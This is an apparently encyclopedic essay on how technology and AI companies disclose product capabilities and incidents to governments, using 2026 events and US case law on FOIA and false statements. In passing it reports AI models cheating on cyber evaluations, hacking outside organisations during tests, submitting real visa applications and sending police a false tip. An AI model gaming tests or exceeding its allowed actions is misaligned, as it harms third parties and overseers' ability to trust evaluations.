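# Voluntary and Compelled Disclosure by Technology Executives to Governments

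## What companies know about their products that governments do not

Capability disclosure means telling a government what a product can do. It is voluntary when a company's executives do it unprompted or at an official's request, and compelled when a law, an order or a valid legal demand requires it and penalizes refusal. The subject is older than artificial intelligence. Makers of computers, chemicals, aircraft and synthetic DNA have all known things about their products that officials did not. In 2026 the subject became urgent for a few AI companies, whose newest models had abilities that interested armies, spies and criminals.

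### Dual-use products

Most of the products in question are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses but can also be used for attacks, weapons or other serious harm. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of them need an export licence under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines dual-use items as those with civil applications as well as applications related to terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction.

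A fast computer is the standard example of a dual-use product. The same machine can forecast the weather, simulate a nuclear explosion or search for the key to a cipher without any modification to its hardware. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* reproduces a list of controlled goods in which computers make up one of ten categories.

The two uses are even closer for an AI model that finds software flaws, because defenders and attackers want the same thing from it until the last step. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff had used to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. An attacker who learned of it before the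 maintainers patched it could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own software.

### Capability disclosure and its neighbours

Companies tell governments about more than their products' capabilities. An incident report concerns something that has already happened. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A customer report concerns a buyer, as when a DNA-synthesis firm tells the police that a stranger has ordered part of a dangerous virus. The firm already understands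 its product and is reporting who wants it. An admission of wrongdoing concerns the company's own conduct, such as a shipment made without the required licence.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) might report, with separate entries for evidence of dangerous capabilities, accounts of actual harm and descriptions of customer screening. In practice the categories overlap, since when a tool breaks into a company's network, the harm is also evidence of the capability. But an incident report comes after the damage and covers only what the product did on that occasion, which may be much less than it could do. The paper notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems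 already in use, so a model that had not yet hurt anybody would not appear in it.

### Why the company knows first

A company has its product before anyone else does. This matters especially for AI models, because engineers often cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the company's researchers learned its extent by testing the model for about a month.

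The tests showed how quickly an outsider's knowledge could become outdated. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a broader test on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and the older models took control of none. An official who had studied Opus 4.6 carefully in March 2026 would have correctly concluded that Anthropic's public model was no great threat as an attacker, but would have been badly wrong about what the company had internally.

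The researchers also learned who could use the ability and how much it would cost. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. The thousand runs that found the old OpenBSD flaw, along with several dozen other findings, cost less than $20,000. A security agency would want these details even more than the headline result, because they bear on whether a small criminal group could do the same. Only someone with access to the model could have learned them.

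Companies also gain an advantage by using their models early. Staff work with a new model for weeks or months before customers get it, and after that the company can see what customers ask for and what breaks. Kolt and colleagues described the result as an information deficit between industry and government. They noted that the first drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

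Companies' knowledge of their own products is also incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models, including an unreleased one that it called Model 2. The company wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its safety practices that month after finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out such risks. An executive may therefore have a well-founded suspicion to disclose rather than a measurement.

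### The gap between internal and public models

By late 2026, the gap between the models AI companies sold and those they kept in-house was in the news. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found these hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

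Her sources are anonymous, many of them are party to the quarrel they describe, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Still, some public evidence supports the basic claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Anthropic had also acknowledged in August that Model 2 was noticeably better than its released models at many internal tasks and that staff used it heavily, though it described the improvement as smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos. It said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. The companies did not dispute the gap in their replies to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

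Release has been the natural time for governments to examine an AI model. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites companies to give agencies access for up to 30 days before a planned release to trusted partners. This timing is a problem for governments when a company does not plan to release a model, because there is no release date from which to count back.

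### Who receives the information

Five bodies come up repeatedly in what follows.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers and is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government.
- BIS, also in the Commerce Department, runs the export controls on dual-use goods and technical knowledge.
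- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, also protects classified networks, and under the June order its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a British ministry, tests leading models and, in the words of the AI Security Institute's *About* page, informs policymakers "across the UK and allied governments".
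- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

Kolt and colleagues proposed that a government body receiving such reports should be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and authority to act, and be independent enough to act impartially. No American body obviously has all four qualities. CAISI has the technical staff but no power to block a release. The NSA is strong on secrecy and expertise, but it is also an eager user of the products. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and judges which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises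 this arrangement because outsiders cannot catch a mistake.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed reports in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were also at odds over who should evaluate models. An executive who wants to tell the government something has to choose which agency to tell, and that choice partly determines what happens next.

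### Other ways for a government to find out

A government's best alternative to waiting for executives to disclose what they know is to run its own tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, which is part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. The government therefore knows more than the public does, but its testers see only what the company hands over. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff and no subpoena power, and companies can leave the arrangement whenever they like, as The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* observed.

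Test results can also mislead. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes a raw score hard to interpret. British ministers also stress, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the institute's controlled tests are not real-world use.

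Testers don't need permission to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The British institute and CAISI together tested one of them, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. The institute also found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These tests are useful, but they give a delayed view of the frontier, and the full delay is longer than four to seven months because the companies had the closed models before releasing them.

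A government that buys a product gets the version on sale, no earlier than its release. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026, and federal customers could use them through an approved service in August. Access through a supplier can vary between agencies or end altogether. Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that in late April the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, did not.

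Intelligence collection is better suited to foreign companies than domestic ones because American law restricts what agencies may gather on Americans and their businesses. Kosiba spoke of talking with developers, not spying on them. Even a successful spy is likely to obtain someone's opinion of a model or a page of scores, and neither lets an analyst ask the model a new question.

Whistleblowers know at least part of what the company knows. Axios' *AI+* (2026), a newsletter, described staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies quitting in protest or going public with their fears in February, and the sources behind the November article are similar. They are good at conveying that something is wrong, but they rarely bring the test data an agency would need to act on. They speak when conscience or a resignation prompts them, and they often go to a reporter first.

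The last route is outside evaluation, in which independent groups test models at a developer's invitation. In a June 2026 letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) described such partnerships as consistent practice at the leading laboratories. Evaluators can notice things that the company's own staff have stopped noticing, but they too can test only the model the developer provides, for only as long as the developer allows. All of these routes depend at some point on the company's consent, except spying, leaks and tests of models that anyone can download.

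### What a government can do with it

The mildest response is to warn people. CAISI published its findings on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Senator Budd praised the work for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products. A government can also repair its own systems. Trump's June order gave defence and civilian agencies 30 days to prioritise cyber defence, and it set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find flaws and distribute patches. Early notice matters a great deal here, because a patch helps only those who install it before the attack.

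Officials can ask companies for delay. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, The Next Web reported. People in the industry worry more about the unpredictability of such requests than about their aim. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) said they wanted rules rather than case-by-case decisions about access.

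Export restrictions go further and can affect people they weren't meant to affect. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, during a dispute over export controls on it. The administration has since lifted the restrictions that caused this.

A government can also classify what it learns. The June order makes the new benchmarks for AI hacking ability secret, and Budd wrote his letter after reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Secrecy keeps attack methods from attackers but also from the hospitals and banks that need to patch against them, so a government cannot both fully classify a capability and warn the public about it. Finally, a government can legislate. Several draft bills in Congress would make CAISI permanent, require evaluations and let it set conditions on release, while some states and the EU already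 have reporting laws.

An executive deciding whether to speak cannot know which of these responses will follow, and some of them would seriously harm the company. Silence is also risky when the same government buys the product, licenses its export and may soon regulate it. Because the government holds that much power, a disclosure may not be fully voluntary even when no law requires it. It is harder to say what executives owe a government in the first place, and how complete an account they must give once they start talking. The practical questions are whether early disclosure changes what officials do, and whether they learn more by requesting information or by requiring it.

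## How free a voluntary disclosure is

Whether a disclosure is voluntary or compelled depends on the law in force, and can vary with the information, the recipient and the date. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California law requires OpenAI and other AI developers to report serious incidents, but state officials said this one fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Anything OpenAI told California about the break-in was therefore voluntary.

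"Voluntary" has a broader meaning in law than in everyday use, and covers a chief executive who talks to officials only for fear of losing an export licence. It helps to ask separately whether a law required a disclosure and what the company stood to lose by staying silent.

### What refusal costs

Some disclosures come without anyone asking. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that staff had found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it would not have been refusing a request, and officials might never have known there was anything to ask about. But it started the review because of OpenAI's incident, when anyone following the news would have wondered about Anthropic's tests too.

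Once an official asks a company a question, a failure to answer is noticeable. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent Anthropic a letter of questions about the incidents. One was whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had noticed odd activity before 23 July. Anthropic's reply did not address that question, and the office asked it again in a follow-up letter. A single member of Congress, unlike a committee, cannot subpoena a company, so the omission led only to a second letter and perhaps some embarrassment for Anthropic.

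Governments can also offer companies something in return for information, such as a licence, a contract, early warning of flaws that other companies have found, or a promise not to punish. A company that declines keeps its secret and goes without the benefit. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers, which would leave a person better off than in the normal course of events, from threats, which would leave them worse off. With governments, the normal course of events is often unclear. Suppose officials impose a new export restriction and then waive it for companies that share their test results. The waiver is a benefit compared with the restriction, but a company that doesn't share its results is worse off than before the restriction.

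Officials sometimes say they will compel an answer if they don't get one. A company can still refuse, but it gains only the time officials need to issue the order, and the order may cover more than the request did. A company that answers early can choose the format and leave out what it most wants to protect.

A company that voluntarily promises to disclose information is less free to withhold it later, even when it is embarrassing. The promise can be anything from a pledge signed for publicity to an enforceable contract. A company that breaks a contract may owe damages or lose the business. A company that breaks a pledge loses trust and perhaps its invitation to future meetings. In the United States, it also runs some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep might qualify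 as deception.

Finally, the law may require the disclosure. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, and a lost export licence could cost it thousands of times as much. But a company facing a legal demand, unlike one under other kinds of pressure, knows what it must hand over, what will happen if it doesn't, and which court can hear its objections.

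### How American courts tell the difference

American courts have had to decide which disclosures count as voluntary in order to apply the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a purpose that has little to do with executives' freedom. FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from someone else. The Act does not define "confidential", but in 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington did so in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*. It held that information was confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

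The same court narrowed that rule in 1992 in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident, compiled safety reports from plant employees' candid comments and evaluations. It gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the agency not share them without its consent (Cowen, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). A campaign group requested the reports under FOIA, and the NRC refused. The court sided with the NRC and held that Exemption 4 protects any commercial or financial information that a company volunteers and would not customarily release to the public (ELR, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*). It kept the stricter 1974 test for compelled information.

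This gave volunteered information stronger protection than compelled information, because publishing a volunteered report might stop the source from providing more. An agency that can demand reports will keep getting them even if it publishes them. Plant employees would also have been less frank if they had expected their comments to be published.

The campaigners replied that the NRC could have ordered the industry to hand over the reports, and that agencies and companies would now have a reason to collude. An agency could accept documents voluntarily provided by a company instead of demanding them, and so keep them from the public. The court answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, objected in dissent that the new rule let a company keep information secret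 because it customarily did so, with no independent check on whether that was reasonable. Her objection is strong for dangerous products, because the companies with the most to hide tend to be the most consistently secretive.

In *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA* (2001), the court decided whether a disclosure was voluntary by looking at the agency's actual legal authority, whatever the agency and the companies had believed or intended at the time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had sent carmakers a seemingly compulsory request for details of their airbags, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted to see the answers. The group argued that the carmakers had believed they had to reply. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more parties, and without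 that approval it cannot penalise anyone for not answering. NHTSA had not obtained approval, so the judges treated the answers as voluntary.

Read together, the two decisions treat a disclosure as compelled only if the agency had the legal power to demand the information and validly used it. The NRC had this power but did not use it, and NHTSA tried to use its power without meeting the conditions for doing so. Congress wrote a similar test into the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which treats a submission as voluntary if the agency has not exercised legal authority to compel it.

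Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company that answers a subpoena has had roughly the same claim to secrecy under Exemption 4 as one that volunteers information. The case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps. The Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm because it found no basis for it in the statute. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

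Special statutes can give volunteers more protection. The 2002 Act exempts qualifying information about critical infrastructure from FOIA and, if the company submitted it in good faith, limits its use in civil lawsuits. The limit on use in lawsuits is important because Exemption 4 only governs what an agency must release to the public and does not stop a court from ordering the same documents produced in a lawsuit. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned, for example, that flaws a company reports to the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse set up by President Trump's June 2026 order could be disclosed if someone later subpoenas the data.

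Exemption 4 covers information that an agency obtained from somebody else, but generally not what the agency's own staff produce. Test results that an AI company hands over therefore qualify, but if the company hands over a model and government testers write their own report on it, the agency may need another ground for withholding that report, such as classification.

### The semiconductor request of 2021

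During the worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department backed a request for information with a threat. In September 2021 it published questions for companies that made or bought semiconductors about their inventories, backlogs and delivery times, and gave them until 8 November to answer. It also asked chipmakers for the three largest customers for each product and the share of sales that went to each. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said publicly that she would use other tools to get the data if companies did not cooperate, the obvious one being the Defense Production Act.

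Under the courts' test, these answers were voluntary. The government may well have had the power to demand the data, but like the NRC it had not used that power, and warning companies that it might do so later did not make their answers compelled. Still, few people in the industry would have called the choice free. The most exposed companies were foreign, such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. Their customers competed with one another and expected them to keep orders confidential.

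TSMC said it had responded without disclosing data on specific customers, and the Korean companies reportedly withheld customer details too. In January 2022 the department announced that it had received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. It reported that the typical chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply. The department did not then compel the companies to provide the missing customer data.

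After the threat, the response rate was high and the answers gave a useful aggregate picture, but the companies largely withheld the most sensitive item. The department never made the same request without a warning, so nobody can say how much of the response the threat produced. The companies still had some freedom, and they used it to decide what to leave out. A government that wants to know what an AI model can do should expect similar omissions, and they will be harder to spot, because a missing test is less noticeable than a missing customer list.

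### The American AI arrangements of 2026

The CAISI agreements are the mildest of the year's arrangements. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes a voluntary programme in which Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can leave at any time without legal penalty, including before its commitments become inconvenient, although its absence from such a short list would be conspicuous.

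Section 3 of the 2 June executive order added the framework for up to 30 days of early government access. Under the framework, developers could also ask whether a model under development counted as a covered frontier model, and help choose the trusted partners that receive such a model before the public does. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but it gives up its say in who gets early access to its model through the government.

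The order also provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which would help a company claim the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court described in *Argus Leader*. But section 5(c) gives no one a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate agreement or another law to sue.

Ropes & Gray predicted that participation might not stay optional in practice. If most of the industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme's terms can become the standard of care that courts, customers and insurers expect, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The firm added that because the benchmarks are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. A careful company would then have to contact the government to find out.

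On 4 August, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy makes the framework a poor basis for compulsion, because American law generally stops an agency from penalising people under a rule it was required to publish but didn't, unless they had actual notice of it. The companies that reviewed the draft had notice, and they also had other reasons to cooperate. In June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, so companies could see that officials were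 able to harm their business even without a penalty clause in the framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence.) Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

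- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

All of this information goes to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to inform a government agency. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements either. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. A signatory that broke its commitments would risk its reputation and perhaps FTC scrutiny. Microsoft, which had an agreement with CAISI,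 was not one of the six signatories and had made no such promise.

### The statement of 9 October

Ten days later the administration's language changed. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In July an Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they complained about the delay.

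Anthropic published an account of several such incidents on 9 October without naming the systems affected. The same day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. They added that the process "is not optional" and that delayed notification would "not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

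The task force's leaders cited no statute or regulation. They mentioned the government's responsibility to protect its systems and the public, and a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, presumably the Accord. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. The Accord cannot fill the gap because none of its four layers has a reporting clause and it binds only its signatories, whereas the task force addressed every AI company.

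Several existing laws come closer to compelling disclosure. The government could use the Defense Production Act to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the task force, can order companies to answer its questions in writing. But the commission itself has to issue such an order, and a statement to reporters does not count as one. Federal computer-crime law, which the June order directed the attorney general to prioritize enforcing, punishes breaking into a system but not a company's failure to report that its model did so.

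Under the test from *Critical Mass* and *Center for Auto Safety*, a report that a company made because of the 9 October statement would be voluntary under federal law. The government may have had the power to require such a report, but it did not use that power. The officials' firm belief that they had imposed a duty makes no difference, and neither would an executive's belief that the company had to obey. If an agency tried to attach a penalty, it might also face the problem NHTSA had, because a standing demand for reports from the whole industry would probably need the budget office's approval. State and European reporting laws apply separately and may cover some incidents.

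The public-records test is a poor guide to how free the companies felt, because it ignores what they believed. American courts use a different test when officials pressure private parties to suppress speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court asked whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action. It considered her tone, her regulatory power, how her listeners understood her words, and whether she mentioned consequences. The case was not about disclosure and gives AI companies no right to withhold incidents, but its test is a better measure of the pressure on these companies. The task force's tone was severe, and it hinted at consequences. Its leaders included the director of national intelligence, the FTC chair and a Pentagon undersecretary, who between them oversee agencies that buy AI, use it and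 investigate the companies that make it.

The statement also lacked details that a legal duty would need. It did not define an incident, and "immediately" could mean right after the event or right after the company discovers it. For the Philadelphia tip, those dates were about two months apart, and a company can shorten the time to discovery only by monitoring its models more closely.

### After the statement

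The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, according to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules. But they put Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system through which laboratories would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

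The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance defining a control incident. One occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases in which a hacker tricked the agent. The guidance also covers near-misses and offers channels for reporting them. Hoefer notes that the practices are voluntary. The White House had declared notification compulsory a week earlier, but the agencies with the expertise to receive the reports were only requesting them.

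Companies had a reason to hesitate before reporting an incident, because a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value those facts as much as a safety engineer would. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration had meanwhile embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A developer that reported an incident might therefore be supplying evidence for a lawsuit against itself, but keeping quiet risked angering the White House.

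By November the administration was offering inducements, at least to the victims of attacks. The task force had been discussing how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). It then recommended that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A memo dated 7 December told agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information that no law requires them to disclose, and to propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) adds that companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported.

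The memo asks agencies for proposals, so a company that reported the next day could not yet count on protection. An older protection was also in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared threat data with the government, but Stan wrote that Congress had let this protection lapse in January, while Constantin had written in November that the law would expire in December. Only Congress can renew it, and Congress could also replace the October statement with a binding duty. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argued in November that Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime for AI incidents. The December memo is mainly about threats that companies face from others, so it is unclear whether the promised leniency would extend to a developer whose own model has broken into somebody else's network.

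## What candour requires beyond not lying

Whatever leads a company to talk to a government, its executives must decide how much to tell. Candour means giving the government the information it needs to understand the situation accurately. American criminal law generally requires much less, and it requires less of a company that volunteers information than of one with a legal duty to report.

### Five acts in one briefing

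Suppose an executive briefs a security agency on a new AI model that can attack computer networks. Her testers tried it on 50 practice networks. With its safeguards on, the model broke into 2 of them. With the safeguards removed, as someone who stole the model might do, it broke into 31, at about $40 each. The company is also training a stronger model that it has not mentioned to anyone outside. An official asks how good the model is at breaking into networks.

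- The executive makes a false statement if she answers that it failed every time.
- She makes a literally true but misleading statement if she answers that it got into 2 of 50 in the standard test, because the official will take that as the measure of its ability.
- She gives a partial account if she reports both results but leaves out the cost.
- She is silent when asked if the official wants to know the cost and she declines to say.
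- She is silent when not asked if nobody brings up other models and she doesn't mention the stronger one.

The first two answers leave the official believing something untrue. After the partial account, everything he believes is correct, but he may not realise that a small criminal gang could afford the attacks. The refusal gives him no figure, but he learns that one exists and that he might try to get it some other way. When nobody asks, he has no such clue. The buyers in Cicero's story of the grain merchant are in the same position, since only the merchant knows that more ships are coming. Whether the silence is wrong depends on what the executive owes the government.

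A misleading truth can be hard to tell from a partial account, because the difference depends on what the listener will infer. If the official wants to know whether only rich states could use the model, leaving out the $40 would mislead him. If the executive presents her two results as everything the company found, she has made a false statement.

### What American law punishes

The main federal law on this, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, or to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A fact is material if it could influence an agency's decision. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath, so an informal briefing counts, and in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) the Supreme Court held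 that even a false "no" to an investigator is enough. An executive who tells an agency that a model failed every time, knowing that it didn't, has therefore probably committed a crime.

The misleading answer is much safer for her because of *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, was under oath when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. He answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means it to mislead, and that the lawyer should respond to an evasive answer by asking a more precise question.

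*Bronston* was about perjury, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to section 1001. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), which concerned a law against false statements to banks and bank regulators. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had borrowed $219,000 in three loans but told officials that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first. The Court held that a statement can be misleading without being false and that the law covered only false statements. It left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's statements were false.

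The reasoning in *Bronston* depends on the questioner recognising an evasive answer and knowing what to ask next. A lawyer in a bankruptcy case knows that people as well as companies have bank accounts, but an official at a briefing may have no idea that the company ran a second test with the safeguards off. The rule therefore works worst where the company knows much more than the government, as it usually does with a new AI model.

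The leading case on concealment is *United States v. Safavian*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2008. David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings. Before going on a golf trip to Scotland with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, he asked the agency's ethics officer whether he could accept the flight. He told the officer that Abramoff had no business with the agency, but did not say that Abramoff was interested in two of its properties or that he himself had been helping Abramoff with them. A jury convicted him of concealment, among other charges.

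The appeals court threw out the concealment convictions because no law had required Safavian to disclose those facts. Prosecutors argued that anyone who starts talking to the government must tell it everything relevant. The judges replied that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing, and that following this advice could not be a crime. A duty to disclose must come from a specific source, such as a statute, a regulation or a government form. The decision did not protect false statements. The court ordered a new trial on the remaining charges, and later in 2008 a second jury convicted Safavian of obstruction and making false statements.

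Together, these cases mean that a company volunteering information may lawfully omit much that a company with a reporting duty must disclose. If a regulation required the executive to report all her test results, hiding the 31 break-ins could be a crime. In a voluntary briefing, it would probably be lawful to leave them out, decline to discuss the cost, or say nothing about the stronger model. Officials can narrow this gap without a new law by asking her to confirm in writing that her account is complete. She can refuse, but if she knowingly signs a false confirmation, she has made a false statement.

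A volunteer who misleads an agency still runs some legal risk, especially if she does it with colleagues. Under a separate law, it is a crime for two or more people to conspire to defraud the United States, which includes obstructing an agency's work by deceit. Prosecutors used this charge against Boeing, and they don't have to identify a false statement to bring it.

### Boeing's pilots and the Federal Aviation Administration

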